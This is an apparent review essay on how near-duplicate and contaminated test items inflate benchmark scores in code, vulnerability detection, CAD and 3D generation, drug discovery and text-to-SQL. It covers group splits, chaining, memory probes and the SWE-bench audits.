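*Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) found duplicates in four datasets used to train security flaw detectors. It scored one detector with and without the test functions that had duplicates in the training data, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC, where 1 is perfect).

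| Dataset | Functions with a duplicate | MCC with duplicates | MCC without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 17% | 0.830 | 0.829 |
| Devign | 10% | 0.284 | 0.244 |
| Juliet | 84% | 0.909 | 0.814 |
| D2A | 98% | 0.774 | 0.141 |

A high rate of duplication doesn't always inflate scores much. Juliet has almost as many duplicates as D2A, but its scores fell much less, perhaps because its artificial examples follow patterns the detector could learn. On D2A, the share of flaws the detector found fell from 63% to 5%. When Croft and colleagues checked a sample of D2A's "vulnerable" labels, 71% were wrong. A detector can reproduce such labels for functions it has memorized but can hardly predict them for new ones, so the labels may account for part of the fall.

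*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger drop, but wrong labels also make this one harder to interpret. The code model StarCoder2 had an F1 score of 68% on Big-Vul but 3% on PrimeVul, a new dataset without exact copies between training and test. In Big-Vul, 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions had an exact copy in training. But PrimeVul also has more accurate labels, and its test functions are more recent than its training functions. The score of Croft and colleagues' detector barely fell when they removed Big-Vul's duplicates, so most of the fall to 3% probably has other causes.

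Removing duplicates by hash can miss copies that differ only in spacing. Another dataset, DiverseVul, had been deduplicated this way, but Ding and colleagues still found that 3.3% of its vulnerable test functions had a copy in the training set. Merging datasets can also introduce duplicates, because they often draw on the same sources. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) found that 54% of the pairs of faulty and fixed code in the dataset CVEfixes were redundant, and that some vulnerabilities appeared in several datasets.

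*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) measured the effect directly by planting test items in the training data of a small code model. Adding a fifth of the test set raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11 on three datasets, and the score rose almost linearly as more was added. This is roughly what the formula predicts if each copy helps only with its own item. But the copies were exact, not near-duplicates, and each fifth of the test set increased the training data by about 7%, so the models compared were not trained on the same amount of data.

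### Program repair and code summaries

The largest drop that duplicates clearly caused was in program repair. VulRepair, a model that fixes security flaws, had a reported accuracy of 44%. Its dataset combined Big-Vul and CVEfixes, which contain many of the same samples. Yadav and Wilson (2025), in *R+R*, found that 796 of the 1,615 distinct test samples, or 49%, were also in the training set. They trained the model again in three ways, averaging six runs each time:

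| Data | Training samples | Test samples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6,776 | 1,706 | 40.4% |
| Shared samples removed from training | 4,387 | 1,615 | 8.9% |
| Shared samples removed from test | 5,183 | 819 | 13.2% |

Yadav and Wilson attribute the difference between 8.9% and 13.2% to the larger training set. This isn't certain, because the two results also come from different test samples. Scoring the first retrained model on only the 819 samples used to test the second would separate the two explanations without further training. Training size can't explain most of the fall from 40.4%, since the training set in the third row includes every distinct sample and leaves out only repeats.

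The measure also favors memorization, because it accepts a repair only if it matches the reference exactly. The first search missed some copies because each sample begins with a tag for the type of flaw, and the same code sometimes has different tags. When Yadav and Wilson ignored the tags, they found another 127 shared samples, and accuracy fell further, to 7.1% or 10.3% depending on which set they removed the copies from.

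When a test set has few duplicates, an upper limit on their effect may be enough. *VulKey* (2026), which describes another repair system, checked 435 PrimeVul test samples with an official tool that looks for code in StarCoder's training data. The tool found 13 of the samples there, and the system repaired two of those. Even if both repairs came from memory, they would add less than half a percentage point to the score. This limit covers only the copies that the tool found, not rewritten duplicates or any spillover.

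Duplicates can stay in a benchmark long after researchers know about them, because removing them makes new scores incomparable with old ones. In *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) reported exact duplicates across the training and test sets of TL-CodeSum, and listed duplication among three dataset features that significantly affect scores. *An Extractive-and-Abstractive Framework for Source Code Summarization* (2022) acknowledged possible duplicates in its two datasets but kept them so that the comparison with earlier systems would be fair. That comparison is fair only if duplicates help every system equally, and Allamanis had already found that they help larger models more.

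## How near-duplicates affect reported results on 3D shapes and CAD

Researchers working on 3D shapes ran into this problem before CAD generators were common. In *What Do Single-view 3D Reconstruction Networks Learn?*, Tatarchenko, Richter and colleagues (2019) examined neural networks that produce a 3D shape from one picture of an object. They wanted to know whether the networks work out the shape from the picture or only recognize the object and output a similar shape from training.

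### Copying as a baseline

Their data came from ShapeNet, a large collection of 3D models of everyday objects such as chairs and cars. They split each of its 55 classes at random, with 70% of the shapes for training and 20% for testing. They then compared three leading networks with two systems that cannot design anything new:

- **Clustering** sorts the training shapes into 500 groups and averages each group into one shape. An image classifier picks the group for each test picture, so the system can only ever output 500 shapes.
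- **Retrieval** converts the picture into a list of numbers that describes a shape, and returns the training shape with the closest list.

Retrieval had a higher mean and median IoU than all three networks, and it did best in 30 of the 55 classes. Clustering beat two of the networks. Tatarchenko and colleagues also calculated the score of a perfect retrieval system, which always returns the training shape with the highest IoU. This system scored far higher than all the other methods. They concluded that a typical test shape has a very similar shape in the training set, and called the split contaminated.

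They also compared the distributions of IoU scores within each class using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution. For most classes, they found no significant difference between the networks and the copying systems, and they inferred that the networks mainly recognize objects. The test alone doesn't show this, because two methods can have the same distribution of scores and make different mistakes.

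The scores were also low. Half of the shapes that the retrieval system returned had an IoU below 0.43, and Tatarchenko and colleagues show that even 0.59 leaves large visible differences. So most of the retrieved shapes resemble their targets but are not near-duplicates in a strict sense. The result shows that a system could lead the benchmark without reconstructing anything, but it is weaker evidence about what the networks had learned.

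Part of the problem was that all ShapeNet models of a class face the same way. When the systems had to output each shape as seen from the camera, retrieval lost more than the two networks that predict volumes or depth maps, and it was no longer a clear winner. (It also had a harder job in this version, since every view of an object counted as a separate shape.)

The same check works for any structured output, and it takes little compute because nobody has to retrain the model under test. For each test prompt, a tester finds the closest training prompt, submits its stored answer and scores it in the usual way. With programs, this means running the stored program on the task's tests. If copying scores about as well as the model, the benchmark gives little evidence that the model can do more than copy. A model that beats this baseline may still rely on retrieval, for example by retrieving a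 plate and changing its dimensions. Any weakness in the scoring also affects the baseline. By IoU, for example, a copied plain plate would score nearly full marks when the correct answer is the drilled plate from earlier.

### Plotting error against distance from the training set

An average score doesn't show whether a model does well only on shapes close to its training data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) checked for this in *Split-and-Fit*. Their system reconstructs a B-rep from points on a part's surface. They trained it on about 20,000 CAD models from ABC and tested it on about 1,000 others. For each test part, they found the nearest training part by Chamfer distance, then plotted reconstruction error against that distance.

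ComplexGen, an earlier system trained on the same data, made larger errors as the test parts became less like the training parts, but Split-and-Fit's error stayed roughly level. Liu and colleagues think this is because Split-and-Fit processes only small patches of the space around a part, while ComplexGen combines information from the whole shape.

Parts far from the training set could simply be more complicated. Split-and-Fit's error didn't rise on the same parts, which counts against that explanation, but the two systems may respond to complexity differently. Liu and colleagues also doubt their measure of similarity. Chamfer distance is affected by size, so it can be large between two cubes of different sizes and small between unrelated parts that happen to be the same size. They suspect this is why their own system's error was slightly higher on some of the most "similar" parts. Aligning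 and scaling the parts first, or using several distances, would make the plot more reliable.

### Do 3D generators copy their training shapes?

In *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) first tested seven distance measures to choose one. They took 133 shapes from generators known to copy and checked how well each measure found the copied training shapes. Light field distance, which compares an object's silhouettes from ten directions, did best. Silhouettes suit chairs and aeroplanes, but they would miss a pocket cut into the face of a machine part.

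They then compared generated shapes with held-out ones. Take every pair of one generated and one held-out shape, and let U be the number of pairs in which the generated shape is farther from its nearest training shape. With m held-out and n generated shapes, the standard score is

Z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12)

A negative score means the generated shapes tend to be closer to the training set than new shapes are. A positive score can mean that the generator is original or that its output is poor, so Pu and colleagues measured quality separately.

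On ShapeNet chairs, with 100 shapes of each kind, the older generator LAS-Diffusion scored −7.02. By the formula, its chairs were closer to the training set in about 79% of pairs. The newer Michelangelo scored 9.25, which corresponds to 12% of pairs. When Pu and colleagues compared models with their entire training sets, the scores ranged from −2.19 to 1.07, and they concluded that recent models generalize well.

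With only 100 shapes, though, the score can miss substantial copying. If a generator copies one shape in ten exactly and the rest are as new as the held-out shapes, its expected score is about −1.2, which is too close to zero to be statistically significant. Duplicates across the training and held-out sets can also hide copying. If one held-out shape in ten also had an exact copy in training, this generator's expected score would be zero.

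To find out what makes copying worse, Pu and colleagues trained their own text-to-3D models on up to 120,000 objects, usually 50,000. Copying increased with larger models, longer training and more detailed prompts. It also increased when they spread the same number of training shapes over more classes, perhaps because each class then had fewer examples. Copying peaked when the prompt steered the output with moderate strength. More training data reduced copying, as did a longer internal description of each shape.

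Rotating the training shapes by random multiples of 90° changed the score from −3.12 to −1.66 at similar quality. The change is smaller than it looks because these tests used 2,500 shapes of each kind. The generated shapes were closer to the training set in about 52.5% of pairs without the rotations and 51.4% with them.

The effect of detailed prompts could matter for CAD, where a prompt may list every dimension and so identify a single part in the training data. But these models generated general 3D objects, not CAD programs, and Pu and colleagues measured copying but not how much it raises a benchmark score.

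### CADENA-Bench

Kabisov and colleagues built CADENA-Bench to test reverse engineering, in which a system receives the shape of a part and has to write a CAD program that rebuilds it. They started with about 60,000 mechanical parts from three public collections, MCB, TMCAD and CADNet. They clustered the parts by shape embedding, checked the clusters by hand and kept one part from each group of duplicates, counting mirrored and slightly altered versions as duplicates. They also discarded assemblies and shapes too simple to be a useful test, such as plain cylinders.

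This left 3,396 parts, or about one in 18. Kabisov and colleagues don't give separate totals for each reason parts were removed, so it's unclear how many of the other 94% were duplicates.

They score results with the Generalized Match Score (GMS), which checks which way a surface faces as well as where it is. The software scales both shapes to fit a cube with sides of length 1 and samples 8,192 points from each surface. A point matches if the other surface has a point within 0.05 whose direction differs by no more than an angle α. Recall R(α) is the share of the target's points that match, and precision P(α) is the share of the reconstruction's points that match. Then

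g(α) = 2 · P(α) · R(α) / (P(α) + R(α))

and GMS is 100 times the average of g(α) for angles from 0° to 25°.

The measure penalizes a solid that fills the right space with the wrong kind of surface. For example, a 12-sided prism that just fits inside a cylinder fills 95.5% of the cylinder's volume, but only a third of the points on the cylinder's round side have a match at a tolerance of 5°.

GMS is much less sensitive to a small missing feature. If a system rebuilds the drilled plate without its hole, only the 2% of points on the hole's wall have no match, so the plain plate gets a GMS of about 99.

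The table gives the average GMS on CADENA-Bench and three older tests. MCB here means a test set of 5,000 parts from that collection.

| System | DeepCAD | Fusion 360 | MCB | CADENA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD-Recode | 92.9 | 85.8 | 54.7 | 48.9 |
| cadrille | 94.8 | 86.8 | 55.0 | 49.8 |
| CADReasoner | 94.9 | 88.6 | 55.2 | 52.9 |
| CADEvolve | 95.3 | 88.2 | 58.3 | 52.9 |
| CADFit | 89.8 | 84.6 | 60.1 | 54.8 |
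| CADENA | 97.0 | 93.3 | 73.7 | 67.0 |

The four earlier learned systems, in the first four rows, fell from 93–95 on DeepCAD to 49–53 on CADENA-Bench. Removing duplicates does not explain most of this fall, because the same systems had already dropped to 55–58 on MCB, which Kabisov and colleagues had not cleaned in this way. Their scores on CADENA-Bench were only another 2 to 6 points lower, and that difference could also reflect the different parts in the two sets.

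CADFit also fell by 35 points. It searches for a program that fits each shape instead of generating one from what it learned in training, so it has little opportunity to recall whole parts. The learned systems fell by 42 to 45 points. The extra 7 to 10 points might reflect their dependence on training data, but CADFit's averages leave out the parts it failed to finish, including 27.5% of DeepCAD and 18.8% of CADENA-Bench.

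Duplicates between DeepCAD's training and test sets can't simply explain the high DeepCAD scores either. *CADReasoner* (2026) reports pretraining that system on about a million programs generated by rules, not on DeepCAD's training set. (Such programs will still produce some common shapes, such as plain plates, by chance.)

The benchmark also does not rule out near-duplicates in training, because Kabisov and colleagues removed them only within the benchmark. The last stage of training for their system, CADENA, used about 4,000 shapes, including 1,500 from MCB. They took these from training sets to keep out test shapes, but a training part can still be a slightly altered version of a test part. CADENA's score on the new benchmark rose from 57.8 before this stage to 67.0 after it. Better use of feedback could explain the whole gain, but finding out whether familiar shapes contributed would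 require comparing the 1,500 parts with the benchmark.

Which results are averaged can affect a score more than near-duplicates do. On MCB, cadrille's score rose from 47.6% to 67.0% when the average included only parts where IoU is defined.

### Choosing varied test parts

In *CADBench*, Doris, Sony and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce repetition while keeping difficulty constant. They grouped parts into ranges by number of faces and embedded pictures of each part with DINOv3. Within each range, they divided the embeddings into 1,000 clusters and chose the part nearest the centre of each. A common shape with hundreds of close variants takes up fewer places in the test than it would in a random sample.

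They ran CADEvolve on four of these sets and on random samples with the same ranges of face counts.

| Source and complexity | Median IoU, random parts | Median IoU, varied parts | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCAD, low | 0.984 | 0.970 | −1.42% |
| DeepCAD, medium | 0.934 | 0.924 | −1.07% |
| ABC, low | 0.929 | 0.928 | −0.11% |
| ABC, medium | 0.618 | 0.548 | −11.33% |

The largest change is 7 points of IoU. Doris and colleagues suggest that the random ABC sample contained more repetitive parts. But the medium range for ABC is 57 to 179 faces, so the varied sample might also contain more complicated parts. On the other three sets, CADEvolve scored above 0.92 on either sample, which left little room for a difference. The comparison also covers only one system.

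### Three causes with similar effects

These results mix three causes. Each can make a score fall when someone cleans or replaces a test set.

**Repeats inside the test set** give common shapes too much weight. Suppose a test has 400 nearly identical plates, on which a model scores 95, and 600 other parts, on which it scores 60. The average is 74. Keeping only one plate lowers the average to about 60, even if the model never saw a similar plate in training. *TraceCAD* used hashing to remove such repeats from DeepCAD's test set, but didn't compare the test parts with the training set.

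**Repeats across training and test** are contamination, which cleaning the test set internally leaves in place.

Harder shapes lower scores even without duplication. Half of DeepCAD's test parts have nine faces or fewer. Doris and colleagues also compared pictures of the parts with a picture of a cube, and the average similarity was 0.56 for DeepCAD and 0.30 for MCB. The average similarity between two parts of the same test set differed much less, at 0.53 for DeepCAD and 0.50 for MCB. This suggests that the type of shape, not the amount of repetition, explains most of the gap between the two tests. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a few copies of each part would barely change an average over all pairs.

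None of the comparisons so far isolates the effect of duplication between training and test sets. Xie and Ju (2025) come closer with a direct audit of DeepCAD's split in *Text-to-CadQuery*, where they trained language models to write CAD programs from text descriptions of DeepCAD parts. They found that 43.7% of the test items had a duplicate in training, meaning an item with the same program or the same B-rep signature (a short summary of the solid). Wu and colleagues' Chamfer distance filter had not removed these duplicates, possibly because of the sampling noise described earlier.

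Xie and Ju then rescored their models on the 4,923 test items without a duplicate, and the results were worse. The table shows the share of outputs that failed to produce a valid solid. The last column can be calculated from the other two and the duplication rate.

| Output format | All test items | Items without a duplicate | Items with a duplicate (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command sequences | 2.66% | 4.13% | 0.8% |
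| CadQuery programs | 4.65% | 6.90% | 1.8% |

The models failed about four to five times as often on items without a duplicate. But simple parts are probably both repeated more often and easier to build, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the models having seen the answer.

### The experiment that would separate them

The size-matched retraining that Larson and Leach used for images of malware could be adapted to CAD:

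1. Sort all the parts into groups of near-duplicates under a written definition. Fix the test set, and mark each test part that has a relative in the training data.
2. Build two training sets around a shared core of parts unrelated to the test. Add the relatives of the test parts to one, and equally many unrelated parts with similar face counts to the other. Match the number of distinct groups too, since extra copies of a part may teach a model less than new parts would.
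3. Train the same model on each set, with several random seeds.
4. Compare the two versions on the same test parts, counting each group of near-duplicate test parts once.

Using the same test parts for both versions keeps the difficulty constant, and counting each group once keeps common shapes from dominating the result. The gap on the marked parts estimates q − d from the inflation formula, and the gap on the other parts estimates the spillover, s. If duplicates added 10 points on the 43.7% of items that have them and nothing on the rest, they would raise the overall score by 4.4 points.

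The experiment wouldn't need much computing, since Xie and Ju's smallest model beat an earlier system after about three hours of training. Their test set has roughly 3,800 items with duplicates, enough to measure a failure rate of about 5% to within about one percentage point. The main complication is that their models started from Qwen2.5, a general language model whose training data may have included some of these parts. Repeating the experiment with a model trained from scratch would show whether that affects the results.

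## Building a test set that has no relatives in the training data

A developer who controls the training data can keep relatives of the test tasks out of it. The usual method is a group split, which puts each group of related artifacts entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Testers of commercial models rarely know what the training data contains, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the date of a task or whether the model can recite its solution.

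### How a group split works

1. Write down what counts as a near-duplicate, and choose a detector that fits the definition.
2. Run the detector on all the artifacts and link every pair it reports.
3. Collect the connected groups. Two artifacts belong to the same group if a chain of links joins them, even if they aren't near-duplicates of each other.
4. Assign each group whole to training or test until both sides are about the right size.

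If all artifacts connected by a chain of links go into the same set, either training or test, no link crosses the split. Smaller groups wouldn't work, because dividing a connected group between the two sets would separate at least one pair of linked artifacts.

In drug research, *Quantum-Circuit Residuals for Receptor Functional Potency Prediction* (2026) links two molecules if their Tanimoto similarity is at least 0.90 or if their atoms connect in the same way. (Tanimoto similarity is the chemists' name for Jaccard similarity, usually applied to the sets of small substructures in two molecules.) For one of the paper's three targets, this gave 494 groups. Of these, 392 held a single molecule and the largest held 119, so it is easy to assign whole groups to either the training set or the test set.

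A group split relies on the detector to find the links between related items. *Building a Dataset for Music Sample Identification* (2026), which splits a dataset of recordings that borrow from each other, warns that missing links create groups that only seem separate. Indirect links give some protection, because two items stay in the same group if a chain of other links connects them. Suppose A, B and C are all near-duplicates of each other and the detector finds 90% of such pairs. It misses the link between A and C 10% of the time, but they end up in different groups only if it also misses at least one of their links to B, so the risk falls to 0.10 × (1 − 0.90²) = 1.9%. This assumes that misses are independent, but the detector may miss every link between a heavily rewritten program and its relatives.

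If someone else has already trained the model on known data, the tester can't move groups between the training and test sets. The remaining option is to delete every test task directly linked to a training item.

### Chaining

Linking near-duplicates can pull most of a dataset into one group that can't be divided between training and test, an effect called chaining. For example, a series of rings could start with a washer 2 mm thick, with each ring 10% longer than the last. If a 10% change still counts as a near-duplicate, every ring links to the next, and after 49 steps the group includes a pipe more than 200 mm long. In *Lo-Hi*, a drug discovery benchmark, Steshin (2023) linked molecules with a similarity above 0.4 and found 95% of them in a single group.

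Detector errors can also cause chaining. If a detector wrongly links one pair in a million, each function in a corpus of ten million gets about ten false links. If links are random, a giant group forms once items average more than one link each, and with an average of ten, that group contains nearly every item. Real errors aren't random, but a tester should still recheck links with a slower, more precise detector before forming groups.

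Combining different kinds of links is also risky, because it can join much of the data into one group. Zheng and Xu (2026), in *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, studied six collections of instructions, such as repair guides and laboratory protocols. They linked steps with nearly the same text, then steps from the same document, and then used both kinds of links together. In Doc2Dial, a set of government documents, the largest group held 1.3% of the steps when they used only text links, 1.6% when they used only document links, and 98.8% when they used both. In the repair guides of MyFixit, the largest group grew from less than 0.2% to 41.6%. In the other four collections, it held 1.5% to 13.8% of the steps with both kinds of links.

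Counting the groups can hide this problem, so Zheng and Xu also calculate an effective number of groups. If group j holds a share pⱼ of the items, then

N_eff = 1 / Σ pⱼ²

Ten groups of equal size have an effective number of 10. Combining Doc2Dial's links leaves 18 groups, but their effective number is only 1.02, which means that one group holds nearly everything. Source code could easily chain into one large group in the same way if a tester linked both near-duplicate functions and functions from the same project, because many projects contain copies of the same library files.

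### Breaking up a giant group

The simplest remedy is a stricter rule for links. *Critical Mass* (2026) tries this on a library of molecules, using a distance that depends on how much structure two molecules share. Linking molecules up to 10 apart puts 95.5% of the library in one group. Lowering the limit to 5 reduces the largest group to 26.5%, which makes an ordinary split with 80% for training possible. But molecules between 5 and 10 apart can then be on opposite sides of the split, even though they may differ only by a change to one ring.

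Under the wider limit, if the giant group goes into training, the test can only use the remaining molecules, which aren't typical. Their median mass differed from the giant group's by 122 daltons (roughly the mass of ten carbon atoms), whereas the training and test medians differed by 12 daltons under the limit of 5. A CAD test built this way might likewise consist mostly of unusual parts.

Another remedy is to keep the rule but delete the items that connect the giant group. Steshin looks for the smallest set of molecules whose removal splits the rest into separate groups of suitable size. Finding the exact solution was too slow for 6,000 molecules, so the method first clusters similar molecules and then works with whole clusters. For a 90/10 split, it removed 1.5% of the molecules in one dataset and 3.8% in another. A simpler method, which splits by molecular skeleton and then discards test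 molecules that are too similar to training molecules, removed 17.0% and 14.2%.

*Refnd* (2026) offers a compromise that divides a large group into densely linked communities and assigns each one to training or test. It then deletes any training items that are still linked to test items. This shrinks the training set but keeps the original definition of a near-duplicate, which seems preferable to loosening the definition until a clean split is possible.

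The threshold still needs a justification, but *ReLaG* (2026) notes that researchers typically set it by convention. Steshin's 0.4 has a better basis than most because, in a study of 143 experts from drug regulators, about half considered two molecules dissimilar at that level. *ReLaG* also describes Hestia, a method that retrains the model at a range of thresholds to show how its performance changes as the test set becomes less similar to the training data. This takes far more computing than a single split.

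### A split that let relatives through

LIT-PCBA is a drug-discovery benchmark from 2020. For each of 15 protein targets, a system has to pick out the few active molecules from a much larger number of inactive ones. Its creators chose the split to reduce bias, but Huang, Knight and Naprienko (2025), in *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark*, found 2,491 inactive molecules in both the training and test sets. For one target, ALDH1, they also found 323 pairs of active molecules with a similarity of at least 0.6, with one molecule in the training set and the other in the test set.

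The 323 pairs matter more than the 2,491 shared molecules because they mean that up to 24% of the 1,343 active molecules in the ALDH1 test have a close relative in training. The shared molecules make up less than 1% of the test's inactive molecules, and some match only because Huang and colleagues ignored how the atoms are arranged in space.

To see whether copying could succeed, Huang and colleagues scored each test molecule by its similarity to the nearest active training molecule. They measured enrichment, which is how many times more active molecules a system puts in its top 1% than random ordering would. The similarity baseline had a median enrichment of 4.15 across the targets, the same as two published systems that compare molecules in 3D.

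That match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all three medians are the score for a single target, MTORC1, where each system put exactly one of 24 active molecules in its top 1%. On average across the targets, the baseline scored 4.35 and the two systems scored 4.66 and 5.21. Also, the 3D systems compared molecules with a small reference set, not with the training data. When the baseline had to use those references, its median fell to 1.30, so resemblance to the training molecules clearly helped it.

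Steshin distinguishes searching for new kinds of drug from improving a known one, where chemists make small changes to a molecule and want to know which changes help. Close relatives in the training data are normal for the second task but spoil a test of the first. Huang and colleagues decided not to publish a corrected version because they would have had to discard so much data that the result would be a new benchmark. Steshin's small losses on other datasets suggest that separating the relatives might mean discarding less data than they feared. But a new split can't add variety, and one target has only 13 active molecules in total.

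### Holding out query templates

For text-to-SQL, the query split from *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* groups questions by their anonymized SQL query and keeps each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set.

The paper tests this with a deliberately limited system that picks a query template from the training data and fills in the blanks, so it can never write a query with a new structure. The table compares this system's accuracy with that of a neural network that can copy words from the question.

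| Dataset | Template filler: usual split, query split | Neural network: usual split, query split |
|---|---|---|
| Advising (university courses) | 80%, 0% | 70%, 0% |
| ATIS (flights) | 46%, 0% | 51%, 32% |
| GeoQuery (US geography) | 57%, 0% | 71%, 20% |

The template filler beats the neural network on Advising's usual split, so a good score there is weak evidence that a system can write new queries. On the query split, 675 of the network's 705 answers for Advising were wrong and, ignoring names and values, matched a query from elsewhere in the dataset. On a dataset called Academic, the same network's score fell only from 81% on the usual split to 74% on the query split. Almost every question in Academic already had its own query, so the two splits were nearly the same.

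Database queries often repeat the same structure. Li, Mimno and Jo (2026), in *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?*, collected 20,489 queries and masked all their names and values, which left 4,587 templates. Just 140 of these covered half of the queries, and 605 covered 70%. A random split would put the common templates in both the training and test sets. Holding out whole templates avoids this, but the score can then vary widely depending on which templates are held out. The seven most common templates average about 290 queries each, and one that size would make up about 7% of a 4,000-query test. Scoring each template separately and then averaging those scores would limit its influence.

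Comparing templates can still miss semantic duplicates. For example, one query can find the most populous state by sorting the states by population and keeping the first, while another selects the state whose population equals the maximum. Their templates differ, but they return the same answer unless two states tie. *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* grouped equivalent queries by hand and found 141 such groups in ATIS alone.

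### Holding out families of parts

The families in *BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) are a natural way to group CAD models. The benchmark has 17,900 CadQuery programs in 106 families, such as bevel gears, springs and twist drills. Each family has a generator that picks new dimensions, often from published engineering standards.

The main leaderboard scores existing models on the whole range of parts, with no families held out. Nobody outside the companies knows which of these parts were in the models' training data. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model twice, once on all 106 families and once with ten held out. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine shape accuracy with use of the right operations.

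| Training data | Score on the 96 other families | Score on the ten families |
|---|---|---|
| Without the ten families | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| With all 106 families | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Test parts that differ from the training parts only in their dimensions are a weak test of novelty. A model trained on the ten families scored 0.82 on new examples of them, while a model trained without them scored 0.46 on the same parts. Some of that gap arises because Zhang and colleagues chose the ten at random from families whose operations were missing from the other CAD datasets in the training mix. The model trained without the ten families scored 0.34 for using the essential operations, compared with 0.99 for the other model. Holding out families that need only ordinary sketches and extrusions would probably lower the score less.

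Family names don't guarantee separation either. A thick washer and a short spacer can be the same ring, so a tester should also compare shapes across families. Linking designs by shape as well as by family brings back the danger of chaining, though. If a few plain rings would join dozens of families, it is better to delete the rings.

### Dates, private authors and fresh variants

When the training data is secret, testers often choose tasks that appeared after the model's training cutoff, the date when its developer stopped collecting data. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) used the cutoff as a natural experiment. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on problems from the contest site CodeForces and the mathematics site Project Euler, published before and after the models' September 2021 cutoff.

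Newer problems might be harder than older ones, so a simple comparison of their pass rates could mislead. Roberts and colleagues therefore controlled for difficulty and checked whether problems that appeared more often on GitHub had higher pass rates. They found this link only among problems from before the cutoff, which is hard to explain without contamination.

If a task was published after a model's training cutoff, the model probably hasn't seen its text, though OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a little data from after its cutoff. But a new contest problem can restate an old one. For example, a contest next month might give a list of daily share prices and ask for the most profit from buying once and selling once. Subtracting each day's price from the next day's turns this into the old exercise of finding the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. In CAD, an engineer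 who models a standard bolt tomorrow will use dimensions that have been in print for decades. A tester can catch some of these cases by searching a large public corpus from before the cutoff, even though it isn't the model's training data.

Privately written tasks can also resemble training data. For GDPval, OpenAI had experts in various fields write the tasks privately. As long as such tasks stay private, no one can copy them into training data. But private authors learned from the same textbooks as everyone else, and one who needs a short Python exercise may well come up with the sum of squares. Tasks that depend on one company's unusual products or code are safer than general exercises.

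Freshly generated variants prove even less, because their author usually starts from a known task. In the Advising dataset, for example, the creators paraphrased questions and swapped in other course names and teachers, so "who is teaching EECS 123?" could become "Who teaches MATH 456 next semester?" The dataset has 4,570 questions but only 211 distinct queries, and the template filler answered 80% of the test questions on the usual split. A model that succeeds on fresh variants hasn't simply stored each answer with its numbers and names, but it may still have stored the template.

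### Marker strings and memory probes

Some benchmark authors put a marker, or canary string, in every file, a long random string that developers can search for to leave the file out of training. A model that can reproduce the marker must have been exposed to it somewhere, but failure to reproduce it doesn't show that the tasks were absent from training. Roberts and colleagues point out that markers failed to keep the benchmark BIG-bench out of GPT-4's training data, partly because nothing forces developers to check for them. Even a careful search will miss semantic duplicates, because someone who explains a task on a blog or solves it in another language has no reason to copy the marker.

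In a memory probe, the tester asks the model for details it could hardly produce unless the task was in its training data. Roberts and colleagues gave models the number of a contest problem and asked for its title, or gave both and asked for the tags that describe its topic and difficulty. A correct title is evidence that the training data included the problem's listing, though not necessarily its solution. A wrong title doesn't rule out rewritten copies in the training data, because these usually have a different title or none.

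### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench, from 2023, tests whether models can repair real software. Each task gives the model a report of a fault or missing feature from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the code from before the developers' fix. The model passes if its change satisfies hidden tests, some of which the developers wrote for their own fix. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that software engineers had checked, and it became a standard measure of progress.

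On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, broken tests and contamination, which need to be treated separately.

**Broken tests** mostly make scores too low. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that the task never mentioned. One imported a function called get_annotation, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and the audit didn't cover the tasks that o3 solved reliably. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark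 itself, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% on its page *SWE-bench Verified* and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Contamination inflates scores. OpenAI first noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. One required a parameter named edit_only that the task description didn't specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that the web framework Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

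OpenAI then built an automated probe. For every task, GPT-5 received the description, the developers' fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw out what another model had memorized, with the option to change its prompts along the way. One judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and for the strongest cases another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer itself. OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found strong evidence of contamination in all three.

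The published examples aren't equally convincing. Gemini, given only a task's number, reproduced its description and the corrected rule for valid usernames. GPT-5.2 was given a hint that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It produced the exact condition in the fix, which also covers a missing password, but a good programmer might have guessed that condition. Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word, but the fix deleted those lines, so they were already in the project and a model taking the test would see them anyway. The quote shows that Claude had memorized the file, but not necessarily the fix. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model had memorized, so we can't tell from the probe how much contamination raised the scores.

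OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro, where its probe found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model recited a complete fix. It withdrew that recommendation on July 8, 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* attributes the withdrawal to broken tasks, not new evidence of contamination. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and engineers in a separate review judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. In one task, the description specified one space but the hidden test required two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

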